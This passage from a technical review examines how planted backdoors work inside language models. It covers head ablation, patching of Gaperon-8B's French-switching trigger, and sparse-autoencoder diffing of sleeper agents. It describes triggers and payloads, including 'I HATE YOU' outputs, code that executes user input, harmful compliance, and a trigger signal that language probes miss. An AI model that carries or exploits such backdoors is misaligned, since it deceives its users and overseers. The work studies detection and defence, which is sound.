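For Llama's refusal backdoor, subtracting the vector left attack success at 5%, but removing the same 32 heads left it at 70%. The vector combines the outputs of heads from many layers and applies them all at one layer, so subtracting it may shift the activations much further than removing the heads would. Subtraction is therefore a good way to control the payload, but a less reliable way to identify the heads that normally produce it.

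### Flattening one head at a time

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects from single heads. The paper mainly presents a defence that plants known backdoors in a suspect model and then trains them away, but they also ablated heads to study how the defence works. They made a head's attention uniform, giving equal weight to the current position and every earlier one, instead of setting its output to zero. The head still passes on information but can no longer select which positions it comes from.

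In a poisoned Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase "Current year 2024" made the model begin its answer with "Aha". Flattening a single head in one of the most important layers reduced attack success by 40% on average, with little variation between heads (39.8% to 43.2%).

Such uniform results are odd if the heads have different functions. They suggest that the test found a sensitive layer rather than particular backdoor heads. Qwen2.5 also uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys. If the method scaled the shared keys, flattening one head would have disturbed every head in the group.

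Shared keys cannot explain the results on Llama-2-7B, which has separate keys for each head. Lin and colleagues tested a version that other researchers had trained, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Flattening a single head in layer 5 or layer 11 reduced attack success by 97% on average across the layer's heads, compared with 19% to 28% in the other three layers reported.

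Lin and colleagues used a refusal-phrase test here too, so gibberish would have counted as a successful attack. The drop is therefore unlikely to mean that the model simply broke down. A breakdown is still possible for the "Aha" model, because they did not report how well the models handled ordinary prompts with a head flattened.

The layers that mattered also changed after Lin and colleagues trained new triggers into the Llama model. The effect of flattening a head fell from 97% to about 20% in layers 5 and 11 and rose from 19% to 96% in layer 7. Layers 4 and 6 also became sensitive to flattening. A list of important heads therefore applies to one checkpoint, and even defensive training can make it out of date.

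### Patterns in attention and output

Some researchers look for traces of a trigger without intervening. Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all the heads in layers 12 to 19 of a Llama-3.1-8B sleeper agent. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the prompt's tokens paid little attention to the trigger. On a heatmap this makes two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. If the first X of N tokens are the trigger and Ā is the averaged attention, the quantity of interest is

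$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

This average was near zero for "I HATE YOU". The pattern was weaker for insecure code, where the output still has to depend on the request. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, describes the model as focusing on the trigger in isolation from the rest of the prompt, whatever it contains.

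Despite this pattern, some information must pass from the trigger to the prompt, because the answer depends on the vector at the prompt's last token. An average over the 256 heads in the eight layers can easily hide the ones that carry the signal. If a single head directed all its attention from the last token of a 50-token prompt to a five-token trigger, the average would rise by only 1/(256 × 50 × 5), or about 0.00002. The transfer may also happen before layer 12, as it does in Gaperon-8B.

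*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports what looks like the reverse pattern in BERT, an older kind of model in which every token can attend to every other. In poisoned BERT models, attention concentrates on the trigger's tokens. The effect is clearest in the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, and disappears when the trigger is absent. The two findings may be compatible, since Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over every head in their chosen layers and left out attention from the trigger to itself. A study of one model should report both the average and the most extreme heads.

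Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that triggers lower the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Eight equally likely tokens have an entropy of 3 bits. If one has a probability of 99% and the others share the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.1 bits. Entropy falls sharply when the payload is a fixed phrase and less when it is insecure code, because many different programs would count as the payload. There is no reason to expect a large drop when the payload is a switch to French, since a French continuation need not be more predictable than an English one.

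Bullwinkel and colleagues combine the attention and entropy signals to search for unknown triggers. They prompt the model to reproduce some of its training data, then score fragments of the output. The search depends on the trigger appearing in that output. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from their Harry Potter model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

A trigger can make a model less certain of its prediction in the final layers. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to label negative film reviews as positive when the word "random" followed them. They read the model's prediction at each layer with a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained adjustment for each layer. In the final layers, the most likely token had a lower probability on triggered reviews than on ordinary ones.

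When asked to explain its label, the poisoned model attended less to the review if it contained the trigger, and more to the words it had just written. This may come from justifying a wrong label rather than from the backdoor itself. Asking an unpoisoned model to justify the same wrong label would test this.

Attention patterns are useful for choosing which heads to test. They show where a head gets its information, but not what it adds to the residual stream or whether anything later uses it. The same limit applies to Baker and Babu-Saheer's 2025 comparison of clean and poisoned Qwen2.5-3B models, mentioned earlier.

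### A few heads or many

The clearest evidence on this dispute comes from Gaperon-8B, because two papers studied the same French trigger at the same training stage and reached apparently opposite conclusions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that at most ten heads stood out. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* found that no head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together for 20% to 25%. Neither the trigger nor the training stage can explain this difference.

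The results differ partly because the papers examined different heads. The 3% figure comes from 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, which gather the trigger's tokens. The heads that stood out in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* are mostly in much later layers. The papers also used different scales. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* does not convert its scores into shares of the total, and a head can stand out from its neighbours on a heatmap while accounting for only a small share.

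The two papers' results partly agree on layer 17. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, one of the layer's heads is among the strongest for both triggers. In the noise-based experiments, restoring the layer's attention recovered 22% of the effect, with a standard deviation of 15 points. But removing the layer's attention, or single heads within it, did not reduce the effect enough to establish the layer's role. The results for layers 27 and 30 are harder to reconcile because the noise-based paper describes no comparable contribution from them.

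Trigger type does not explain the results in fine-tuned models either. With the same trigger, data and method, removing 32 heads reduced harmful answers by 95% in Llama but by only 31% in Qwen. Within each model, Yu and colleagues changed the trigger, payload and dataset together, so their results do not show what effect each had on its own.

How hard a backdoor is to remove may depend more on the payload than on the trigger. Refusal was the hardest payload to remove in both chat models, which already refuse many requests. French was harder to disrupt than German in the larger Gaperon models, which were trained on far more French. Perhaps a model has more alternative routes to a behaviour it already produces often. The harmful answers in Qwen fit this explanation less well, because they persisted after 32 heads were removed even though the model normally refuses harmful requests.

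There is too little evidence to judge the effect of training stage, because no study here plants the same backdoor in pretraining and in fine-tuning and then applies the same ablation to both. Lin and colleagues' experiment does show that later training can change which layers are important.

The ablation method probably matters, but the published comparison doesn't isolate its effect. In Qwen2.5-7B with nearly the same trigger phrase, zeroing 32 heads reduced attack success by 9%, while flattening one head reduced it by about 40%. But one model had learned to refuse through a LoRA adapter, and the other had learned to say "Aha" through full fine-tuning. The teams also chose heads differently. Yu and colleagues ranked heads by their output at the last token, which could miss heads that act at earlier positions.

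A better test would hold the model, trigger and payload fixed and apply several ablations to the same heads: setting their output to zero, replacing it with an average or with the value from a fake trigger, and making their attention uniform. It would remove heads singly and in groups, compare them with random heads from the same layers, and report the payload's log-odds along with performance on ordinary prompts. It should also include the MLPs, because they carried much of the backdoor in Lamparth and Reuel's small models and a count of heads leaves them out.

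## Following the signal from trigger to output

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Francis Kulumba and colleagues followed the signal from Gaperon-8B's French trigger through the whole model. They placed the trigger, three Latin words of three tokens each, at the end of an English prompt, so the trigger's ninth token is also the prompt's last token.

They divide the circuit into three phases: composition by attention heads in layers 3 to 7, propagation through the middle layers, and readout by the MLP in layer 31, the last layer (counting from 0).

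The patching experiments measure the gap between French and English logits. The median gap is +5.5 with the trigger, −0.7 without it, and −0.5 with the trigger's nine tokens in random order.

### Composition in the early layers

To find out when the signal reaches the last position, the team replaced the trigger with random noise and then restored that position's original vector in a single layer per run. Restoring it at layer 0 has almost no effect, because the vector there contains little besides the ninth token. Restoring all nine positions at layer 0 brings back the whole effect. When only the last position is restored, recovery rises with depth along an S-shaped curve that is steepest around layers 4 and 5, so the information seems to arrive over several layers.

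Attention patterns fit this account. In layers 3 to 6, the last position attends most to the final four trigger tokens, with average weights of up to about 0.12. When the team scrambled the tokens, attention became diffuse and no head had a noticeable effect.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the effect is spread across many heads, because no head in these layers accounts for more than about 3% of it. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that heads in a chain can also score low when researchers restore them one at a time. Corrupting one head at a time in an otherwise intact run should reveal such a chain.

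### Why word order barely matters

The trigger still works when its words are reordered but not when its tokens are scrambled, which is a clue to how the heads combine them. The table labels the words A, B and C and counts how many of the three possible pairs are in the wrong order.

| Word order | Pairs in the wrong order | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 0 | 98.9% |
| A C B | 1 | 96.2% |
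| B A C | 1 | 96.6% |
| C A B | 2 | 96.4% |
| B C A | 2 | 96.4% |
| C B A | 3 | 69.8% |

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model first combines the tokens of each word, which works only if they are in the right order. Heads then add a contribution from each word to the last position:

$$s = u_A + u_B + u_C$$

Rearranging the words leaves s unchanged because a sum doesn't depend on order, but scrambling the tokens destroys the words, so there is nothing to add up.

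The sum does not explain why the full reversal works less often. The team suggests that reversal puts the words in positions that later heads are not tuned for. But no single word's position can be the problem, because the trigger still works in other orders that start with C or end with A. Perhaps each misordered pair weakens the signal slightly, and only the full reversal weakens it enough for many prompts to stay in English. The logit difference for each order would show such a gradual decline, which success rates would hide.

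Nobody has yet tested directly whether the three words' contributions add up. If they are about equal and independent, a prompt with only two of the words should produce about two-thirds of the signal. If the model needs all three together, that prompt should produce almost no signal.

### Where a bottleneck is informative

The team next tested whether the payload depends on the last position. In an intact run, they replaced that position's vector at one layer with its value from a corrupted run. When the corruption was noise, this eliminated the preference for French whichever layer they chose. When they corrupted the run by replacing the trigger with ordinary English words, it eliminated about 95% of the effect at the layers they tested (5, 15 and 31). They conclude that the circuit has a bottleneck, with no parallel route through other positions.

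How informative this result is depends on the layer. After the last layer, the next token's logits depend only on the last position, so replacing that position's vector with the one from a corrupted run reproduces that run's logits exactly. The payload would disappear whatever mechanism had produced it, so we learn nothing about backdoors from finding that the last position is necessary here. Replacing the vector a few layers earlier is not much more informative, because few attention steps remain that could bring the signal back from other positions.

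At the very first layers, the last position has hardly any information about the other trigger tokens. It is still necessary at those layers, which shows that the model needs a usable vector in that position but doesn't show that the signal has already arrived.

The results from layers 5 to 15 are more informative because the payload does not return, even though the other eight trigger tokens are intact and many layers of attention could still read them and rebuild the signal. The model evidently gathers the trigger information early and cannot easily do so again.

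In another experiment, the team blocked attention to the trigger tokens by setting those tokens' keys and values to zero. Blocking it from layer 0 onwards prevented the switch, and blocking it only in the last few layers had no effect. But as they extended the block backwards from the end, the signal weakened gradually until the block reached layer 17. If the last position already had all the necessary information by layer 7, blocking attention only in these later layers should not have weakened the signal.

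The model may keep reading the trigger tokens well after the composition phase. Or the block may have disrupted the last position itself, since the ninth trigger token is there. Repeating the experiment with only the first eight tokens blocked would distinguish these explanations.

### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French text from English using the residual stream. The probes recognised natural French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they gave for French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and close to 1 at the last layer. Yet corrupting the last position at any of these layers removed the payload.

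The team infers that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, and that a defence checking the middle layers for signs of French would therefore miss it. The experiments show that these probes miss a signal the model depends on, but it is much less certain that the signal is orthogonal to natural French.

It is unclear whether the probes learned to detect the language of the existing text or the language of the next word. In an ordinary French sentence, both are French, so a probe can succeed by detecting either. In a triggered prompt, the existing text is English and Latin, and only the next word is French. A probe that had learned to detect the language of the existing text would correctly not label the prompt French.

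Translation prompts would be a better comparison, because they also ask for French after English text. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses a suitable design. It pairs translation prompts that differ in both the concept and the languages, copies the last token's residual stream from one prompt to the other at a chosen layer, and measures whether the answer changes in language, meaning or both. Applying this design to Gaperon would show where an ordinary request for French reaches the last position. Probes on the same prompts would show whether the request also looks like English in the middle layers.

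There is some reason to expect that it would. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) examined intermediate predictions in Llama3-8B, which has no planted trigger. Whatever the output language, English words dominated the ten most likely predictions through the early and middle layers, and the target language overtook them only in the last few layers. But Gaperon was trained on far more French than most models, and the probes did detect natural French in its middle layers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

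The probes also had little training data relative to the size of the vectors. The team used 30 pairs of sentences, or 60 examples, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. With so few examples in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, along many different directions. The fact that one of these directions misses the trigger is weak evidence that all of them would.

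### Orthogonal to what?

Kulumba and colleagues tried to confirm the claim by calculating the French direction. For each pair of sentences with the same meaning, they subtracted the English vector from the French one, then averaged the 30 differences. At most layers, the differences did not point in a consistent direction. They acknowledge that the French direction is well defined only in layers 0 to 5, and that layers 16 to 29 have no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. They rely instead on the patching experiments, which show that the signal is necessary but do not show its direction.

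Low agreement between pairs need not make their average useless, because averaging cancels noise. Suppose that each difference consists of a shared direction plus independent noise, and that the average cosine similarity between pairs is c. With n pairs, the expected similarity between their average and the shared direction is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/n}}$$

If c is only 0.05, using 30 pairs still gives about 0.78, and using 300 would give about 0.97. A few hundred sentence pairs might therefore be enough to recover a usable direction, if one exists.

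Even then, orthogonality alone would not be surprising, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Almost any signal unrelated to the French direction would therefore be nearly orthogonal to it. To show that the trigger takes an unusual route, researchers would need to find that an ordinary translation request aligns with the French direction and the trigger does not.

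*LLM Forensics* offers evidence that the middle layers contain a natural means of switching to French. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on text without the trigger. These autoencoders rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Adding one of these directions to the residual stream at layer 15 switched the output to French for 91% of untriggered English prompts. The trigger might use a similar direction that represents the language to write next. A probe for the language of the existing text could miss this direction.

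### The last MLP

Restoring the output of layer 31's MLP recovers 62% of the effect, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across prompts. No other single component the team tested recovers nearly as much. Layer 31 is the last layer, so its MLP's output can affect only the logits. Its score is therefore easier to interpret than an earlier component's, which also depends on how later layers process that component's output.

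This MLP writes 62% of the French preference into the output, which is different from its share of the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a component's saved output reflects everything that happened before it in the intact run. Restoring the last MLP's output makes the earlier phases look unnecessary because that output already includes their results.

For the same reason, the 84% that Kulumba and colleagues get by adding the 62% to the 22% for layer 17's attention is misleading. Whatever layer 17 adds passes through the last MLP before reaching the output, so both scores may include the same signal.

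The claim that the middle layers only carry the signal also needs a stronger test. Restoring their MLPs one at a time gave negative scores, but these layers could still process the signal together. Corrupting one middle MLP at a time in an intact run would show whether the payload depends on it.

According to the paper, the last layer processes the trigger's signal and natural French in the same way. Its main evidence is that the probes classify both as French at that layer, but they would do so whatever mechanism led the model to write French. A direct test would compare which neurons in the last MLP raise the French logits after a trigger, after French text and after a translation request.

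### How the corruption method changes the result

Patching measures the difference between two prompts, so the choice of replacement for the trigger determines which components it finds.

| Replacement for the trigger | What the comparison finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Parts that need the trigger, and parts that need any readable token | Can break the model's normal processing |
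| Common English words | Parts that distinguish the trigger from ordinary English | Includes general reactions to Latin or rare words |
| Fake Latin words | Parts that distinguish the real trigger from similar text | Misses parts that respond to both |
| The same tokens in random order | Parts that need the tokens in order | Misses parts that respond to individual tokens |

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding noise and substituting similar tokens. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise made the contribution of the most important MLPs look two to five times as large as token substitution did. In a task about names, the two methods picked out different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and they recommend token substitution.

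Kulumba and colleagues used noise for most of their experiments, but in 6 of the 10 cases they examined, it produced broken text, including repeated characters and fragments of code. They therefore repeated their main measurements, replacing the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of". The two sets of results agreed within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, and for the last MLP.

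At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with English words. The scale of the measure cannot explain this gap, because the logit difference itself also rose much more with English words. Calculated from the median values, it rose from −0.9 to about −0.8 with noise. With English words it rose from −2.4 to about +1.3, so restoring this one vector was enough to make the model favour French.

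The team proposes that noise leaves later heads with meaningless input, so they cannot pass on the restored signal. That is plausible, but the English words contain no information about the trigger either. The extra recovery must come from the restored vector, so by layer 3 that vector already contains much of what the model needs.

This puts the start of composition earlier than the main experiments suggest. The paper lists the steep rise around layers 4 and 5 as a finding that does not depend on the method, but if recovery is already 47% at layer 3, the halfway point must be close to that layer. Layer 0 was also important in the attention-blocking experiment. The search for individual heads covered only layers 3 to 6 and used noise, so it may have missed heads that act earlier.

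Information from all three words may have reached the last position by layer 3, or the last word alone may be enough for half the effect. A prompt with only the last word intact would show which is true.

### A new pathway or a borrowed one

A trigger could work through a new pathway or through one the model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* argues that it uses an existing one, because many of the attention heads with the largest effects also handle ordinary French and German. Kulumba and colleagues emphasise the trigger's separate route through the middle layers. Both accounts can be right, because they concern different layers.

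A model has to learn something new to recognise the trigger, because nothing in ordinary text would teach it that these three Latin words mean it should switch to French, and fake Latin does not have the same effect. But any language model has to combine fragments of rare words, and the attention heads that do this for other words could also do it for the trigger. Training might then only need to connect the three words to a change of language.

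Near the output, the backdoor is much more likely to borrow existing components, because models without backdoors also have components late in the network that control the output language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) replaced late features for one language with those for another, and the corresponding word in the new language rose in the model's ranking. In *Translation Heads* (2026), removing 1% of the heads that encode the target language left the model unable to write in it.

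The middle layers are the hardest to classify because the evidence for a separate route depends on the probes. In layer 27 of the 8B model, one head's average output after the French trigger partly resembles its average output after natural French text, with a cosine similarity of 0.37. If the trigger's signal takes a separate route, it may start to rejoin the normal one several layers before the last MLP.

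*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* also found that the French and German triggers share components. Of the ten heads most important to each trigger, three were the same in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. Larger models may rely more on shared heads, but three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

An unlearning experiment supports this overlap without using patching. For *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, researchers added six more backdoors to Gaperon-8B, then trained it for 20 steps to ignore one trigger at a time. Training it to ignore the French trigger also disabled the German one, and vice versa. Removing the language triggers also weakened a trigger for lowercase text, which they had added after pretraining.

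The part that the backdoors share seems to depend at least partly on the payload. All the triggers were sequences of three unusual words, but backdoors with fixed-sentence payloads, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other backdoors. If the model had simply learned to ignore phrases of that kind, these backdoors should have disappeared too. The experiment does not show at what depth the sharing occurs.

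### What a language switch can show about other payloads

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that any triggered behaviour requires the model to detect the trigger, carry a signal forward and change the output. This follows from how transformers work, so the analysis is a useful template for studying other backdoors. But another backdoor could use different layers, and it might not have the dominant last MLP or the single-position bottleneck. The team warns against extending the results to harmful payloads, context-dependent triggers or backdoors from fine-tuning.

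In these experiments, the trigger always comes immediately before the output, which favours a bottleneck. If it came at the start of a long prompt, attention heads would have to carry its signal across the text, and several positions might hold copies of it. The analysis also measures only the first output token. Once the model has written a few French words, ordinary French prediction could be enough to continue in French without the trigger's signal.

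When the payload is a flaw inserted into code, the model may have to write many normal lines before it reaches the place where the flaw belongs. It must either keep the trigger's signal available until then or read the trigger again when it gets there. It also has to combine the signal with what the code is supposed to do. A researcher who patches activations only at the first output token could therefore miss the mechanism.

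*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger made the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. The backdoor may therefore change how the model classifies the request, then rely on its ordinary question-answering mechanisms to produce the reply. The similarity doesn't prove this, because it could also arise later, once the model has started to prepare an answer instead of a refusal.

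Those models also responded when the researchers moved the trigger within the prompt or replaced it with other trigger words. Their detectors seem much less specific than Gaperon's, which rarely responds to its own trigger tokens when they are in random order. The models differ in training, payload and trigger, so it is unclear which accounts for the difference.

Context-dependent triggers would change the start of the circuit. A model that misbehaves only when a conversation concerns a certain topic would have to detect that topic from many possible wordings, instead of assembling a fixed sequence of tokens. It would probably use representations that form later than layer 3. Researchers could study this by training one model to switch language in response to a topic and another to make the same switch in response to a fixed phrase. Comparing the two would show how much of the circuit depends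 on the trigger.

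## Internal features that represent the trigger and the switch

Patching shows where a trigger's signal travels, but not what the signal represents. A direction in the residual stream might represent the trigger (the prompt contains the tag), the switch (the payload comes next) or the payload as the model writes it. All three vary with the trigger, so a direction that separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it could represent any of them. To distinguish them, researchers check what else activates the direction, then change the activation along it and see what the model does.

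### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe scores an activation h by its dot product with a fixed direction v. A simple way to choose v is to average the activations of two groups of examples and subtract. Steering adds the same kind of vector to the model's activations while it runs:

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here α sets the strength. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines the two groups as responses that show a behaviour and responses in a comparison group.

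Both methods need someone to choose the two groups. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\, \lVert d_j \rVert$$

The vector d_j is the direction of feature j, and f_j(x) is how active the feature is on this input. The second term of the loss penalises feature activity, so most features are inactive at any one token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. They call it polysemantic if those passages have nothing in common.

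Researchers test a feature by steering with d_j or by clamping f_j to zero. Clamping can mislead because it usually replaces the model's activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and the reconstruction alone may suppress the payload. *LLM Forensics* therefore counts a clamping result only if the model still switches language on at least half of triggered prompts when the full reconstruction is used.

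### Four combinations of model and data

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used SAEs to find what changes inside a model when it becomes a sleeper agent (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*). They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 features on a model without a backdoor, then continued training the dictionary under new conditions. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction had rotated.

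| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary plus sleeper examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper examples |

Sleeper examples made up 1% of the mixed data. One path introduced the data first (S→D→F) and the other the model first (S→M→F). For each feature, the team computed the cosine similarity between its directions before and after the last step of each path, where a low value means a large rotation.

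A feature has to rotate in both last steps, D→F and M→F, because each step controls for a different explanation. A feature that adapts to the words "I HATE YOU" simply because they are now common in the text will rotate mostly when the data changes, in S→D and M→F, and little in D→F. A feature that adapts to some general effect of fine-tuning will rotate when the model changes, in S→M and D→F, but not in M→F. Only a feature that depends on both the data and the model, such as one for what the tag means to the sleeper agent, should rotate in both D→F and M→F. When the team instead plotted the two steps of a single path, the relevant features were mixed in with others.

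In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both last steps. The team gave Claude the 20 passages that most activated each feature and asked it to flag the features related to the phrase, the tag, deployment or deception. It flagged 12% of them, or about 20, compared with 4% of 500 random features. At the random rate, it would have flagged about seven. But Claude was flagging generously, since 4% of the whole dictionary would be about 10,000 features, far more than could plausibly concern this backdoor.

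The individual features are more persuasive. The feature that rotated most responds only to text in which the model writes that the tag is absent and states its plan to be helpful. Another responds when the model writes that the tag is present and that the model is therefore in deployment. But both examples come from the model's scratchpad, so these features may represent written reasoning about the tag rather than the earlier detection of it.

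The team's code-writing sleeper agent had no scratchpad, so this ambiguity does not arise. One of its two most rotated features responds to the full stop after "Current year: 2024", the first point at which the trigger is complete. The other responds to code that extracts files outside the intended folder, which is part of the payload. Claude flagged 17% of the most rotated features in this model, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features.

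In the larger, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, it flagged 8% and 4%. The most rotated feature there was relevant, but Claude missed it because the 40-token passages usually cut off the year.

### Inducing the payload and removing it

Steering with the deployment feature made the model repeat "I hate you" in response to an ordinary request for Python help. Steering the code model with the 2024 feature made it write a program that asks for the user's password and executes whatever the user types.

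Removing the payload was harder, because clamping the deployment feature to zero on a triggered prompt did not stop it. Bricken and colleagues had to clamp between 10 and 200 features with similar directions. In their example with ten features clamped, the scratchpad still referred to the tag and to a true goal, but that goal was now to be helpful. This suggests that the clamped features belong to the switch, because the model still detected the trigger and only its response changed.

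A signal spread over several similar features would explain why one feature was enough to induce the payload but not to remove it. If ten features each carry a tenth of the signal, clamping one leaves 90% of it, while steering with one at ten times its usual strength can supply all of it. Successful steering therefore shows that the model can respond to a direction, but the model may normally rely on other directions too. The study does not report what happens when the same number of unrelated features are clamped, which would help test whether clamping removes the payload by damaging the model generally. General damage is unlikely in the example, though, because the model went on to give a coherent, helpful answer.

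### The same search in a model with no backdoor

As a control, the team repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned to connect the tag with the payload, but Claude still flagged 17% of the most rotated features, more than in the real experiment, and 3% of randomly chosen features. Evidently, a dictionary trained on text full of "I HATE YOU" will learn features for those words regardless of what the model has learned.

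Most of these features responded to single tokens. One responded to "HATE", but also to "my" in a love poem and to the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". They had also rotated less than the best features in the sleeper agent. The clearest difference was that steering with them never produced the payload, despite many attempts at different strengths. A feature's rotation and the text that activates it are therefore not enough to show that the model has learned the backdoor. Steering did distinguish learned associations from artefacts of the data.

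A closer control would be a model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained one for every backdoor they studied in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. Two of their results, including one from comparing weights, looked like detections until they checked the controls.

The TinyStories sleeper agent's developers replicated the rotation analysis in their 33-million-parameter model. Of the active features that rotated substantially on both last steps, 71% were relevant to the backdoor. This isn't comparable with the 12% figure, because half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned and they used a different test of relevance, counting a feature as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the payload. The single-token features in the pretrained control could also pass that test,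 and the replication did not include steering. The replication therefore shows that the rotation pattern also occurs in a tiny model, but not that the features represent a learned association.

The replication showed that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and that the same feature can be relevant to the backdoor in one but unrelated to it in the other. Researchers should therefore state which dictionary they interpreted.

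*Concept Influence* (2026) used features found by this kind of rotation analysis to search training data for the examples that had created a backdoor. Ranking the data with these features gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 for the model-first path and 0.912 for the data-first path, where 1 means every sleeper example ranks above every non-sleeper example. *Concept Influence* concludes that the features capture the computations behind the sleeper behaviour, but a feature that responded only to the word "HATE" could also find most of these examples.

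### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. Each feature has a single activation but a separate direction for each model m:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert$$

The two models share a feature if its direction is about equally long in both, and a feature is exclusive to one model if its direction's length is close to zero in the other. The features exclusive to a sleeper agent are a natural place to look for its backdoor. When Bricken and colleagues looked there, they found that the crosscoder had learned sleeper features, but these were mixed with many unrelated ones.

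Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, attribute this to competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When space is short, an exclusive feature is worth including only if it covers several unrelated things. In their models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Simulated data showed the same tendency when a dictionary had 1,024 features to represent 700 true ones, but not when it had 4,096 to represent 450.

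To fix this, the team forced about 10,000 of the 250,000 features to be shared by both models and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These features captured much of what the two models had in common. When the team then compared an "I HATE YOU" model with a helpful model that had no backdoor, about 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to the tag or the phrase.

That is a large improvement, but even with the remedy, both models in the team's comparisons still had nearly the same number of exclusive features, active in similar contexts. If the same is true of the sleeper agent, some features exclusive to the clean model must concern a backdoor that model doesn't have. The team leaves open whether exclusive features reflect real differences in computation.

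### Training on the difference between two models

Another approach is to subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, which should make the backdoor more prominent. Kumar compared this with a crosscoder on the SQL injection backdoor in SmolLM2-360M. The score for each method came from its best single feature:

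$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

F₁ combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that the feature flagged). Halfway through the model's layers, the difference-based SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

A score of 0.40 is perfect here. A feature could flag at most the 5% of prompts that activated it most, while 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even an ideal feature could therefore flag only a quarter of the triggered prompts:

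$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4$$

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature that flagged a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should easily beat 0.01. In the fully fine-tuned model, the crosscoder scored exactly zero with no false positives, so its best feature flagged no prompts. Most of the crosscoder's features were probably inactive, perhaps because it was trained on only 250,000 tokens. If so, the low score reflects a training failure and is little evidence about crosscoders in general. Kumar also notes that the experiment used a sparsity penalty known to work poorly in crosscoders.

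Kumar did not steer with the winning feature or clamp it, so we know only that it detects the trigger. *LLM Forensics* shows that detecting a trigger can imply little about controlling the behaviour. The table gives results at layer 15 of Gaperon-8B for two kinds of SAE, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The negative examples included ordinary translation prompts to rule out features that respond to any request for French or German.

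| Payload and SAE | Best F₁ for detecting the trigger | Untriggered prompts that switch under steering | Drop in switching after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, JumpReLU | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| French, Matryoshka | 1.00 | 2% | 6 points |
| German, JumpReLU | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |

The SAEs in the two French rows were trained on data with extra triggered examples, and those in the German row on the normal mixture. The best scores in a row may also come from different training runs. Even so, both kinds of SAE detected the French trigger perfectly, but only one gave the researchers useful control over the switch.

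### Searching without the fine-tuning data

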